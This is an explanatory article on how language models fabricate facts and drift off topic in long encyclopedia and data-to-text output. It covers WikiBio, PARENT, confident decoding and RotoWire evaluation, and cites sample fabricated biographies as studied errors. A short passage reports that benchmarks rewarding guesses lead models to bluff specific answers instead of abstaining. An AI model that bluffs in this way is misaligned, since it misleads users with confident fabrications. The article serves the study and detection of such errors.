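# Factual fabrication and topic drift in long machine-written encyclopedia text, and how they are detected

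## What fabrication and drift mean in machine-written reference text

A language model is a computer program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a text, and it can write by adding one likely word after another. Since about 2016, researchers have used such models to write reference text, at first single sentences of biography and more recently whole encyclopedias. The results read well but contain fabrications, which are specific claims, such as those giving a name, date or place, that neither the model's input nor real-world facts support. Long texts also show semantic drift, a loss of truth, relevance or coherence that grows as the text continues. Off-topic drift is the narrower term for text moving away from its subject.

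Computer programs were writing encyclopedia articles before language models existed. Reeves and Simperl (2025), in *Machines in the Margins*, a review of 51 studies on generating Wikipedia content, report that the first Wikipedia bot turned US census results into articles, and that automatic articles make up more than half of the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions. Older text generators filled in templates or followed hand-written rules. According to Qi, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation*, their designers put accuracy first, which often made the prose stiff. If a template has a slot for the population and the figure is missing, the slot stays blank. Language models write far better prose, but they rarely leave a blank, even when they lack the information to fill it. Stronger models have solved only part of this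 problem. On *HalluWorld* (2026), a test set built in artificial worlds where the testers control every fact, the strongest models made almost no mistakes about what they directly observed but still made memory errors.

### One token at a time

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the opening "So long and thanks for", after which their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program draws one token according to these odds, adds it to the text and computes fresh probabilities for the next place. If it drew "all", then "the" now leads with 0.77. Each token therefore depends on the prompt (the text a user supplies) and on everything the model has already written.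 The probability of a whole text is a product, in which the bar means "given":

P(text) = P(word 1) × P(word 2 | word 1) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) × …

This procedure has no step for looking up facts. When a biography reaches the words "She was born on", a date nearly always comes next in ordinary prose. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so if the training text held nothing about this woman's birth, they spread over many plausible dates, and the draw produces one of them anyway. If the probability is spread evenly over 365 days, the chance of drawing the right one is below 0.3%. The resulting sentence looks just like one with a well-documented date. The invented date then becomes part of the text that all later words depend on, so an age at death given three sentences later may well agree with it.

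Users can make a model's choice of words less random by lowering a setting called temperature. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of the most likely word from 0.44 to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises that probability to 0.95. A lower temperature makes the output more repeatable but does not ensure that it is true, since the most likely continuation of a text about an obscure person can be wrong.

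In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also observe that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" rather than the safer "sometime in autumn".

Kalai and colleagues explain these errors statistically. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one from others. For such arbitrary facts, they derive a lower bound on the error rate of a model fresh from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They warn against blaming the errors entirely on the phrase "was born on", because people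 also produce one word at a time, and a writer who does not know a date can finish the sentence differently or never start it. Later training could teach a model to abstain, but most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who tune their models to these tests reward guessing.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model declines to answer by default. Activity associated with familiar names switches this default off. This can happen by mistake when a name is familiar but the model has learned nothing else about the person, and the model then invents an answer. Biographies of half-famous people are probably most affected, though the experiments did not test that.

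The same researchers found that the model picks a rhyme word before it writes the line leading up to it, so writing token by token does not rule out planning. *Know When To Stop* (Spataru, Hambro and colleagues, 2024) contrasts today's models with older systems that laid out the content first, and argues that without this step models focus too much on local coherence and lose the larger structure. The rhyme finding is weak evidence against that argument for an article of several pages, because it shows planning over only one line.

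### Agreement with the input, agreement with the world

Some models write using only what they learned in training, while others are also given structured data, such as fields, tables or graphs. The usual example is the infobox, the panel of key facts beside many Wikipedia articles. *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain* (Lebret, Grangier and Auli, 2016) treats an infobox as a set of field-value pairs and makes the probability of each word depend on the table as well as the preceding words. This makes words from the table more likely but doesn't rule out any other word in the vocabulary, so the model can still write a place name that isn't in the table.

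Text generated from an input can be judged on faithfulness, which is agreement with the input, and on factuality, which is agreement with the world regardless of the input. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) separated the two in a study of news summaries, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) adopted the distinction for text generation in general. Both papers also divide unfaithful output into two kinds. As Ji and colleagues define them, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the input, and an extrinsic hallucination adds something that the input can neither confirm nor refute.

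An invented case makes the terms easier to hold on to. A model receives this infobox:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Name | Tove Aldersund |
| Date of birth | 12 May 1881 |
| Place of birth | Bergen |
| Occupation | Botanist |

Suppose the infobox is correct, and that letters and school records outside the input show that Aldersund taught in Trondheim and never won a medal. The model writes five sentences.

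| Sentence | Infobox | World | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tove Aldersund was a botanist. | Supports it | True | Faithful |
| She was born in Bergen on 12 May 1891. | Contradicts the year | False | Contradiction (intrinsic) |
| She taught for some years at a school in Trondheim. | Silent | True | True addition (extrinsic) |
| In 1923 she won a gold medal for her study of lichens. | Silent | False | False addition (extrinsic) |
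| The botanist Henrik Moe mapped the mosses of Iceland. | Silent | True | True, about someone else |

The wrong birth year and the medal are fabrications. Someone who has only the infobox can catch the wrong birth year but can't tell which of the medal and the teaching post is fabricated. Both claims are unverifiable until that person finds the school records. The birth sentence also gives the correct place, day and month, so labeling the whole sentence false is harsh. Many researchers therefore first split a text into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information.

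The sentence about Moe's mosses is true but does not belong in the article. Neither faithfulness nor factuality describes this fault well, which is why Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, gave the people checking their biographies a separate label for irrelevant statements. Drift and fabrication can also overlap. If the model had written that Aldersund herself mapped the mosses of Iceland, it would have turned a fact about Moe into a false statement about Aldersund. Spataru and colleagues found a similar error in a biography of the actor Matthew Perry by Meta's Llama 2 model, which placed him in a fraternity at the University of Southern California. Perry had only intended to enroll there, and the same phrase about the fraternity appears on his father's Wikipedia page.

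When the input is wrong, a text can be faithful to it and still be false. Qi and colleagues give the example of a news text that calls Taylor Swift's album *1989* "1988". A summary that repeats the error is faithful to the news text, while one that silently corrects it is unfaithful even though it is true.

Researchers have disagreed about whether a true addition counts as a fault. Maynez and colleagues accept it when it improves the summary. Ji and colleagues note that it can help, but that most of the literature treats it with caution because nobody can check it against the input. Early results support that caution. Maynez and colleagues had annotators compare one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles with the articles themselves. Depending on the system, between 73% and 79% of the machine summaries contained something the article did not support, and even for the best system over 90%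 of these hallucinations were erroneous. Those systems are long obsolete, but the study's finding about the human reference summaries they had learned to imitate is less dated. Of these, 76.9% also went beyond the article or altered it, since the journalists drew on background knowledge. This mismatch is called source-reference divergence, and a model trained on such pairs learns to add unsupported detail.

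The meaning of these terms has since shifted, which causes confusion. For Kalai and colleagues, an extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or external reality, so it is always an error of some kind. By the older definition, the claim about Aldersund's teaching post is extrinsic even though it is true. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the change from disagreement with a source to disagreement with the world, and proposes that every study name the "reference world" against which it judges. In one of its examples, a model has just been given a text saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked for his address, it replies that he is fictional. A researcher who studies summaries would call this a hallucination, while one who studies question answering might call it correct. Under the paper's scheme, a claim can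 be true, false or unknown, and only a false claim is a hallucination. The claim about the medal would be unknown if judged against the infobox alone, and false if judged against the school records.

### Why researchers test on encyclopedia text

Encyclopedia prose contains many checkable facts. The ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues examined averaged about 155 words and 35 facts, or one fact for every four or five words, while a short story of that length might contain none. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they are specific and leave little room for opinion, and because their subjects cover many nationalities and professions and range from the famous to the obscure. That range lets researchers see whether errors increase for subjects with little training text.

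Machine-written biographies can also be compared with human-written Wikipedia articles. Min and colleagues needed a reference that covers people reasonably well and seldom contradicts itself, and Wikipedia does both. Its infoboxes supply the structured input without extra labour. Lebret and colleagues collected 728,321 biographies, each with its own infobox. But a detail missing from a Wikipedia article, such as a school in Trondheim, may still be true. Wikipedia is also standard training material, so a high score on a well-known person may partly measure how well the model reproduces the article it is checked against.

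### More errors and a higher error rate

Longer texts contain more errors, and would even if the model's error rate stayed constant throughout. If each fact has a 98% chance of being correct, independently of the others, a text of 10 facts has an 82% chance of containing no errors. That chance falls to about 36% (0.98⁵⁰) for 50 facts and to under 2% for 200.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general formula. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of making no errors falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. If a model gets each fact right 98% of the time, the chance that a text has no errors drops below one half at the 35th fact. At 99%, it drops below one half at the 69th, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length a model can write with the same chance of no errors. Liu and colleagues count an output as hallucinating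 if any claim in it is false. By that measure, a model's long texts look worse than its short ones simply because they are longer.

The same arithmetic underlies a well-known argument that language models are bound to fail at long outputs. If each token has a 1% chance of error, a passage of 100 tokens is correct only 37% of the time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces the argument to the computer scientist Yann LeCun and disputes its assumptions that all tokens are equally risky and that errors are independent. Grammar and neighbouring words settle most tokens, and on one estimate only about 9% depend on distant context. One error can also lead to others in the words that follow. The paper replaces the single error rate with two, a higher one for the few tokens that matter and a lower one for the rest. Nobody has measured both rates together on one benchmark,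 so the formula is unconfirmed, but the objection to independence seems right, and it affects how many articles contain errors at a given error rate. Suppose 100 biographies contain 50 facts each, and 100 of the 5,000 facts are wrong, an error rate of 2%. About 36 biographies would be free of errors if the errors fell independently, but 90 would be if the errors were concentrated in ten biographies with ten each.

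Counting error-free texts cannot show that the error rate itself rises as a text goes on. If a biography has 50 facts, with an error rate of 1% in the first 25 and 3% in the last 25, the chance that it contains no errors is about 36%, almost the same as with a steady 2% rate. Detecting the rise requires recording where in the text each error falls, or comparing the share of wrong facts in short and long texts.

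Sinha and colleagues tested why models make more errors as a text grows, using a task far simpler than writing. They gave models a small dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best in the first round of tests, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell, which would not happen with a constant error rate. The growing text might itself have reduced accuracy, or the models' earlier mistakes might have led to new ones, which is called error propagation. To separate these causes, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong totals. With a fully correct record, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so length alone did some harm.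 Accuracy fell further with every increase in planted errors, except in models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to encyclopedia articles, because every turn of the adding task is equally hard, while the facts in a biography vary in difficulty. Min and colleagues found that facts late in a biography are less often correct, and they suggest two likely reasons. One is error propagation, in which earlier mistakes lead to later ones. The other is that biographies open with nationality and profession, which the training text mentions often, and give rarer details later. If the later facts are harder to begin with, comparing accuracy by position alone cannot show how much of the decline is due to earlier errors.

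## WikiBio: biographies written from infoboxes

WikiBio, a set of infobox biographies that Lebret and colleagues collected in 2016, became a standard test set. Each of its 728,321 examples pairs an infobox, taken from the English Wikipedia of September 2015, with the first sentence of the same article. A model has to write the sentence from the infobox. Counting punctuation marks as words, the average infobox has 53 words and the average sentence 26, of which only nine or ten also occur in the infobox. Many of the rest, but not all, are connecting words such as "was" and "the". Lebret and colleagues left longer biographies to future work. Other researchers later built datasets of multi-sentence texts written from tables, and others had the language model GPT-3 write whole passages about people in WikiBio.

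### Copying fields and guessing the rest

The 2016 model had a vocabulary of 20,000 common words, which leaves out most surnames, so it needed a way to copy names from the infobox. At each step it gave every candidate word a score and turned the scores into probabilities:

score(word) = vocabulary score + field score

The vocabulary score reflects how well a word fits the ten words before it. The field score depends on which infobox field contains the word and where in that field it appears, and it is zero for a word that is not in the infobox. Once the model has written the first word of the name field, the second word of that field gets a large bonus. After the birth date, the words of the occupation field get a bonus. If the infobox has no occupation field, no word gets that bonus, and the model chooses the person's occupation based on the vocabulary score.

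The model invented an occupation for Frederick Parker-Rhodes, an English linguist, mathematician and mycologist whose infobox did not state his occupation directly. The simplest version of the model copied his name and dates correctly and used the past tense, since the infobox gave a death date, but described him as an Australian rules footballer who had played with Carlton. According to Lebret and colleagues, it had chosen the most common occupation on Wikipedia for a dead person. A fuller version, which also used all the fields and words in the infobox, described him as a British computer scientist known for computational linguistics. This was a far better guess, but the model reached it in much the same way, by writing what usually goes with such an infobox.

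The example also showed an error in the data. The model copied a birth date of 21 November 1914 from the infobox, but the article's first sentence gave 21 March.

The training did not specifically discourage such guesses because, as Lebret and colleagues acknowledge, it penalized a wrong nationality or occupation no more than a wrong "the".

### Sentences that contain more than the infobox

The training sentences themselves were the main cause of the guessing. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers whether the Wikipedia sentences, known as references, contained only information that a reader could infer from the infobox. Three workers judged each pair, and by majority vote only 38% of the references passed. The other 62% showed source-reference divergence. The workers' agreement was only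 fair (0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), partly because they differed over what counts as a reasonable inference. A later group of annotators similarly found 32% of the references fully supported.

The entry for the voice actress Susan Blu shows what divergence looks like.

| Part of Wikipedia's sentence | What the infobox has |
|---|---|
| Susan Maria Blu | "Susan Blu", and the birth name "Susan Maria Blupka" |
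| born July 12, 1948 | The same date |
| sometimes credited as Sue Blu | Nothing |
| American | A birthplace in Minnesota, so a fair inference |
| voice actress, voice director | "Actress, director", with no mention of voice work |
| casting director | The same |
| in American and Canadian cinema and television | Nothing |

Training raises the probability of every word in the reference, whether or not the infobox supports it. The penalty for each word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model gives "voice" a probability of 0.01 after "an American", the penalty is 4.6; at 0.5, it is 0.7. The word "actress" in an infobox doesn't show whether the person does voice work, but the model can lower its average penalty by learning how often such details appear with similar infoboxes. When it later writes about someone new, it adds a detail of the same kind.

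Divergence doesn't explain all unsupported content. Tian, Narayan and colleagues (2019), in *Sticking to the Facts*, note that models add such content even after training on cleaned references, and suspect that the models learn false correlations between parts of the data. In one of their examples, which fits this explanation better than divergence, a standard model wrote "district 41" for Robert I. Marshall, a Delaware state senator whose infobox placed him in the 3rd district.

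### Why word overlap rewards the same fault

Researchers usually used BLEU to compare these systems. BLEU is based on the share of an output's one- to four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. ROUGE is similar but gives more weight to how much of the reference the output reproduces. Both reward similarity to the reference, so if the reference contains facts that are not in the infobox, an output can score well by imitating them.

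Dhingra and colleagues illustrate this with the drummer Michael Dahlquist. His infobox gives his dates, his occupation and his birthplace, Seattle, but not his band. The reference text describes him as a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm. Dhingra and colleagues wrote three example outputs that differ only in their endings, and scored them with BLEU, ROUGE and their own metric, PARENT.

| Ending | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
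|---|---|---|---|
| a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| a drummer | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| a drummer from Seattle, Washington | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

BLEU ranks the fabricated band first, because that ending shares the most wording with the reference. ROUGE ranks the most informative true sentence last.

### How PARENT works

PARENT compares an output with both the reference and the infobox. It works on n-grams, which are sequences of n words. The simpler of its two versions first estimates how well the infobox supports an n-gram g:

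w(g) = words of g that occur in the infobox / n

Precision is the share of the output that has support. An n-gram gets full credit if the reference contains it, and otherwise gets w(g). If c(g) is the number of times g occurs in the output, and r(g) is the fraction of those occurrences that the reference matches, then

precision = Σ c(g) × [r(g) + (1 − r(g)) × w(g)] / Σ c(g)

Recall has two parts. Reference recall measures how much of the reference the output reproduces, but weights every n-gram by w(g), so that unlisted facts drop out. Here k(g) is the number of times g occurs in the reference, and m(g) is how many of those occurrences the output matches:

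reference recall = Σ m(g) × w(g) / Σ k(g) × w(g)

Infobox recall takes each field, finds the largest number of its words that appear in the output in the right order, divides by the length of the field and averages over all the fields. A weight λ between 0 and 1 then combines the two parts, and the final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

recall = (reference recall)^(1−λ) × (infobox recall)^λ

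PARENT = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Tove Aldersund, the invented botanist with four infobox fields (name, birth date, birthplace Bergen and occupation), can serve for a small calculation. Suppose that the reference is "Tove Aldersund was a botanist and teacher". One system writes "Tove Aldersund was a Bergen botanist" and another "Tove Aldersund was a Danish botanist". Using single words only:

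| | Bergen botanist | Danish botanist |
|---|---|---|
| Words also in the reference | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Precision | 6/6 = 1 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Reference recall | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| Infobox recall | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Recall, with λ = 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| PARENT | 0.93 | 0.77 |

PARENT can tell the two sentences apart, unlike plain overlap, because "Bergen" is in the infobox and "Danish" is not. Neither system loses points for leaving out "teacher", which has a weight of zero. The example sets λ by the rule Dhingra and colleagues propose for cases without human ratings, in which 1 − λ equals the reference's own infobox recall, here two fields out of four. The full metric also calculates precision and reference recall for sequences of two, three and four words, then takes geometric means, replacing any zero with a tiny positive number.

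To test the metric, Dhingra and colleagues collected 8,800 human comparisons of sentences about 1,100 people. Across four very different systems, PARENT's correlation with the human ranking was 0.91, against 0.55 for BLEU. Across 13 settings of a single system, the correlations were 0.76 for PARENT, 0.41 for BLEU and −0.59 for ROUGE, so a developer who tuned the system by ROUGE would have tended to choose worse settings. The raters preferred the best system's sentences to Wikipedia's. This is partly because they were instructed to penalize sentences for including information that wasn't in the infobox, even if it was true. The study therefore supports PARENT as a measure of faithfulness to the infobox, but it did not test factuality.

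PARENT is much weaker on individual sentences. When Dhingra and colleagues used it to pick the better of two sentences, it agreed with the human choice only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. It also checks only whether a word occurs somewhere in the infobox, so "Bergen" would still get full credit in a sentence claiming that Aldersund died in Bergen.

### Confident decoding

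Tian and colleagues tried to make a model hold back when the infobox gives it nothing to say. They started from a pointer-generator, a network that can either copy a word from the input or generate one from its vocabulary. For each word they computed a confidence score:

C = A + (1 − A) × P

A is an attention score between 0 and 1 that measures how much the word choice drew on the infobox. P is the probability that a separate language model, which has little access to the facts in the infobox, gives the same word. Stock words such as "born" have a high P, so they get high confidence even if A is low. A copied name also gets high confidence because its A is high, but an invented profession tends to have a low A and a low P. With A at 0.3, for instance, a stock word with P at 0.95 gets a confidence of 0.97, while an unexpected noun with P at 0.01 gets 0.31.

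During training, the program samples words from each reference, favoring words with higher confidence scores, and the model learns only from the sampled words. The program starts by keeping each word with a probability of one half and learns the confidence scores as training proceeds. Eventually it mostly skips the parts of a reference that the infobox doesn't support. When the model writes, the confidence score also shifts its choices toward better-supported words.

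Annotators judged 500 sentences from each system. Confident decoding raised the share of faithful sentences from 79.6% to 86.8%. Coverage, the share of infobox fields that a sentence uses, fell from 39.4% to 37.8%, and average length fell from 19.1 words to 17.0. BLEU fell from 41.1 to 38.1 even though faithfulness improved. Another system had nearly the highest BLEU in the comparison, 45.4, but only 66.4% of its sentences were faithful.

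In two sample outputs, the confident version stops before naming an occupation, where the standard pointer-generator invents one. For Frank Lino, a member of the Bonanno crime family whose infobox had no occupation but did have the caption "FBI surveillance photo", the standard model wrote "American criminal defense attorney". The confident version wrote that he "is an American" and stopped. For Constant Vanden Stock, honorary president of the Belgian football club Anderlecht, the standard model wrote that he was an American figure skater, and the confident version stopped after "was a".

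Tian and colleagues also built variants that delete low-confidence words, which can recover some coverage but produce more broken sentences. The variants still described Vanden Stock as American. They also placed the Australian footballer Rohan Robertson at Carlton, the club that the 2016 model had assigned to Parker-Rhodes. Robertson played for North Melbourne, but his infobox named no team.

### Labels for individual words

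Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, addressed the noise by giving the model an extra input that measures how much unsupported content each reference contains. A user can then ask for a sentence with no unsupported content. Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation*, objected that one number for a whole sentence is too coarse, because most references mix supported and unsupported phrases. In their comparison, Filippova's method had a PARENT recall of 40.5%, against 45.0% for a standard model.

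Rebuffel and colleagues instead labeled every word in the references automatically. Their program gives a noun, adjective or number a score of 1 if it occurs in the infobox. Otherwise the score depends on how often the word accompanies similar infobox entries across the dataset. The program then averages the scores within each phrase and marks every word in a phrase as unsupported if the average is below 0.4. On 300 sentences, the labels matched human judgment for 87.5% of words, but the program found only about 60% of the words that people had marked as unsupported.

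The model trained on these labels runs three decoders, the parts of a network that produce words, in parallel. One handles content, one handles unsupported material and one handles fluency. At every training step, the fluency decoder contributes half of the combined signal. The other half comes from the content decoder if the next word is supported, and from the decoder for unsupported material if it is not. This lets the model learn from complete sentences without learning to treat unsupported phrases as content. The user sets the weights when generating text, and Rebuffel and colleagues chose 0.4 for content, 0.1 for unsupported material and 0.5 for fluency.

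The automatic labeling program marked 4.2% of the words from a standard model as unsupported, compared with 1.4% of the words from the new model. This comparison favors the new model, which had trained on labels from the same program, so the human ratings are better evidence.

| Source of the sentences | Fully factual | Infobox fields used | Fluent or mostly fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia references | 32.0% | 4.47 | 98.7% |
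| High-BLEU system | 55.0% | 4.45 | 97.4% |
| Standard model, unsupported words deleted from its training text | 86.1% | 4.07 | 93.5% |
| Three-decoder model | 76.6% | 4.46 | 99.6% |

Deleting the unsupported words before training produced the most reliable sentences but reduced coverage by about 9% and made the text less fluent. The three-decoder model kept the coverage, but its accuracy was almost ten points lower. Adding the weight of the decoder for unsupported material to that of the content decoder raised PARENT precision from 79.0% to 80.4% and lowered recall from 46.4% to 45.0%, so the trade-off between accuracy and coverage also appeared within a single model. These percentages are not comparable with those of Tian and colleagues, whose annotators also accepted facts that appeared only in the reference.

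### Newer data and models

The networks behind these results were tiny by current standards, and developers no longer need to train a model on WikiBio to get a fluent sentence from an infobox. Later work has mostly moved from infoboxes to knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as "Tove Aldersund, place of birth, Bergen".

The largest change was in how researchers make training pairs. WikiBio's creators paired an existing infobox with an existing sentence and assumed that they matched. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) instead started from the text to make graph-to-text data. They collected the first sentences of about six million Wikipedia articles and used Llama 3, an open model from Meta, to extract the triples from each sentence. They wanted each sentence to contain all of the information in its triples and nothing else. A filter that generates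 questions and checks the answers then removed fewer than 2% of the pairs. The resulting dataset, WikiOFGraph, has 5.85 million training pairs.

Human reviewers and GPT-4o both found far less text in WikiOFGraph that could not be inferred from the triples than in three older automatically built datasets. WikiOFGraph had about as little as WebNLG, a much smaller dataset written by hand. Some divergence remains. In one example that Kim and colleagues present as a good pair, the sentence says the Los Angeles Lakers signed the basketball player Dennis Hamilton "as a free agent", but the triples give the team and the date and not the free agency.

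The cleaner data improved results. Kim and colleagues trained the same model, T5-Large, on each dataset and tested it on 1,000 examples written by people. It scored 45.9 BLEU after training on WikiOFGraph and 40.4 after training on the best of the older automatic datasets. WikiOFGraph is also larger and more varied than most of its rivals, so better matching does not explain the whole gain.

Shahane, Sirohi and colleagues (2026), in *Factual and Edit-Sensitive Graph-to-Sequence Generation via Graph-Aware Adaptive Noising*, show that good training pairs don't remove the problem. They tested several models trained on WikiOFGraph on 100 graphs in which they had swapped one entity for another, and used an automatic matcher to count the entities in each output that were not in the graph. T5-Large added 1.54 per text on average, and smaller models added up to 3.1. The swaps probably made the task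 harder than usual, so ordinary rates may be lower. General-purpose models such as OpenAI's o4-mini came close to the trained models on BLEU without training on such pairs, but the study did not count the entities they added.

Shahane and colleagues' own model uses diffusion instead of writing word by word. It starts from random noise and refines the whole text over many steps, so it can revise early choices. In training, it adds less noise to entity and relation words that are hard to recover. The model added 1.08 entities per text, about 30% fewer than T5-Large, although their BLEU scores were almost identical (0.654 and 0.658 on a scale from 0 to 1), so word overlap is still a poor guide to fabrication. It is unclear whether the method caused the improvement, because T5-Large had trained on only 100,000 pairs and the diffusion model on 80% of the dataset. A slightly smaller version of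 the diffusion model, with the same noise method, added 2.03 entities per text, no fewer than older diffusion models did.

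## RotoWire and WikiTableT: longer texts written from tables

*Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) introduced RotoWire, a dataset for studying the problems of writing basketball game reports from tables of statistics. A one-sentence biography can use most of its infobox, but a game report has to leave out most of the statistics, order the rest sensibly and combine some of them, for example to say which team led at half-time. Because the report covers many players with similar figures, a model can also copy a number correctly but attach it to the wrong person.

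RotoWire pairs the statistics of about 4,900 games in the NBA, the North American professional basketball league, with reports by professional writers. The average report has 337 words, about 13 times the length of a WikiBio sentence, and the average game has 628 records, compared with about 20 per infobox. Each record has an entity, a type and a value, such as "Russell Westbrook, points, 50". Wiseman and colleagues also collected 10,900 reports by fans, averaging 805 words, but their models did very badly on these, with a best BLEU score of 1.78. Many fan reports focus on things that are not in the tables, a more extreme form of the source-reference divergence in WikiBio.

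### Turning sentences back into records

Wiseman and colleagues found BLEU unsatisfactory for long reports because it mainly rewards fluent wording. They reasoned that extracting facts from a report is much easier than writing one, so a program could extract the facts and compare them with the table. Their extractor pairs every name in a sentence with every number in it. A classifier then labels each pair with a record type, such as points or rebounds, or as unrelated.

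Training the classifier takes no hand labeling, because the program can look up each pair in the game's table. Some pairs match two records. In one game Rodney McGruder had 5 rebounds and 5 assists, so "McGruder" and "5" could refer to either. The training penalty is then −log(P(rebounds) + P(assists)), which is low as long as the two probabilities add up to nearly 1. The classifier learns the difference between the two types from pairs that match only one record.

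The extracted records give three scores. Relation generation is the number and share of records in the machine's report that agree with the table. Content selection uses precision and recall to compare the records in the machine's report with those in the human report on the same game. Content ordering measures how similarly the two reports order their records, by counting the insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps of neighbors that turn one list of records into the other.

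Here is an invented game in which Harbor beat Ridge.

| | Points | Rebounds | Assists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor (team) | 104 | 44 | 25 |
| Ridge (team) | 98 | 40 | 20 |
| Adams (Harbor) | 27 | 6 | 4 |
| Brook (Ridge) | 21 | 11 | 3 |

The machine-written report reads, "Harbor beat Ridge 104–98. Adams had 21 points and 6 rebounds, completing a double-double." The human report reads, "Harbor beat Ridge 104–98 behind 27 points from Adams. Brook had 21 points and 11 rebounds." A perfect extractor would find four records in the machine-written report.

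| Extracted record | In the game's table | In the human report |
|---|---|---|
| Harbor, points, 104 | Yes | Yes |
| Ridge, points, 98 | Yes | Yes |
| Adams, points, 21 | No (21 is Brook's figure) | No |
| Adams, rebounds, 6 | Yes | No |

Relation generation is 3/4, or 75%. Content selection has a precision of 2/4 and a recall of 2/5, since the human report contains five records. Turning the machine's list into the human one takes two substitutions and one insertion, so content ordering is 1 − 3/5, or 40%. The claim of a double-double is also false, because a double-double requires at least ten in each of two categories, such as points and rebounds. This error doesn't lower any of the scores, since the phrase contains no number to extract.

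### Neural networks against templates

Wiseman and colleagues tested several neural networks that could copy values from the table. The "joint copy" version selected each word from the table values and the ordinary vocabulary together. The "conditional copy" version first determined whether to copy and, if so, selected from the table values alone. Some versions were also trained to reconstruct the records from the network's internal states. The networks were compared with a simple template program that wrote a sentence about the result, six sentences about the top scorers and a stock ending.

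| System | Relation generation | Correct records per report | Selection precision | Selection recall | Ordering | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 99.3% | 49.6 | 18.5% | 64.7% | 8.0% | 6.8 |
| Joint copy with reconstruction | 61.2% | 11.0 | 21.6% | 26.5% | 9.1% | 10.9 |
| Conditional copy | 71.8% | 12.8 | 22.2% | 27.2% | 8.7% | 14.5 |

The templates had the lowest BLEU score, although nearly all the records the extractor found in them were correct. More than a quarter of the records it found in the best network's text were wrong. A few of these were probably extraction errors, because even the human-written reports scored only 92% on relation generation.

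The near-perfect score for the templates did not cover their stock ending, which always said that one team would next host the Dallas Mavericks and that the other would travel to play the Bulls. This must have been false for almost every game, but the extractor could not check it because the tables had no records about future games.

In a sample report by the conditional copy system, the Utah Jazz beat the Houston Rockets 117–91 in Salt Lake City, and both teams have the same win–loss record. The report also describes the Rockets as the better shooters and states that they outrebounded "the Rockets" 49–49 and secured "the victory in front of their home crowd", although they lost and were playing away. Wiseman and colleagues suggest that the system produced the last phrase simply because it was likely in such a report.

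Human raters also checked single sentences and found 3.05 supported and 1.48 contradicted facts per sentence from the conditional copy system, compared with 1.65 supported and 2.31 contradicted from joint copy. The extractor's scores ranked the two systems in the same order. The raters also reported 0.70 contradicted facts per sentence in the human reports, which seems too many for professional writers and suggests that the raters made mistakes as well.

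Later models that were pretrained on large amounts of text before training on the tables were still more fluent than accurate. In *Towards Improving Interpretability of Language Model Generation through a Structured Knowledge Discovery* (2025), three graduate students rated reports on 30 games from a RotoWire variant. On a scale from 0 to 5, the pretrained model BART scored 4.27 for fluency and 3.37 for accuracy. Adding a component that searches the table for structured knowledge raised accuracy to 4.03 but lowered fluency to 3.73.

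### Which errors the extractor misses

On game reports outside its training set, the extractor was over 90% accurate but recovered only about 60% of the relations supported by the records. These figures don't measure how many of a report's errors it catches, since many errors concern things the tables do not record. People have to find the errors by hand to measure that.

In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) asked three people to mark every error in a report, classify it and correct it, and the majority decided each case. Where a sentence could be corrected in more than one way, the annotators chose the correction with the fewest changes, so a sentence that gave a player someone else's points and rebounds counted as one wrong name instead of two wrong numbers. The protocol tests factuality (whether a statement is true),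 not faithfulness (whether the input data support it), so a correct guess about the next opponent was not an error.

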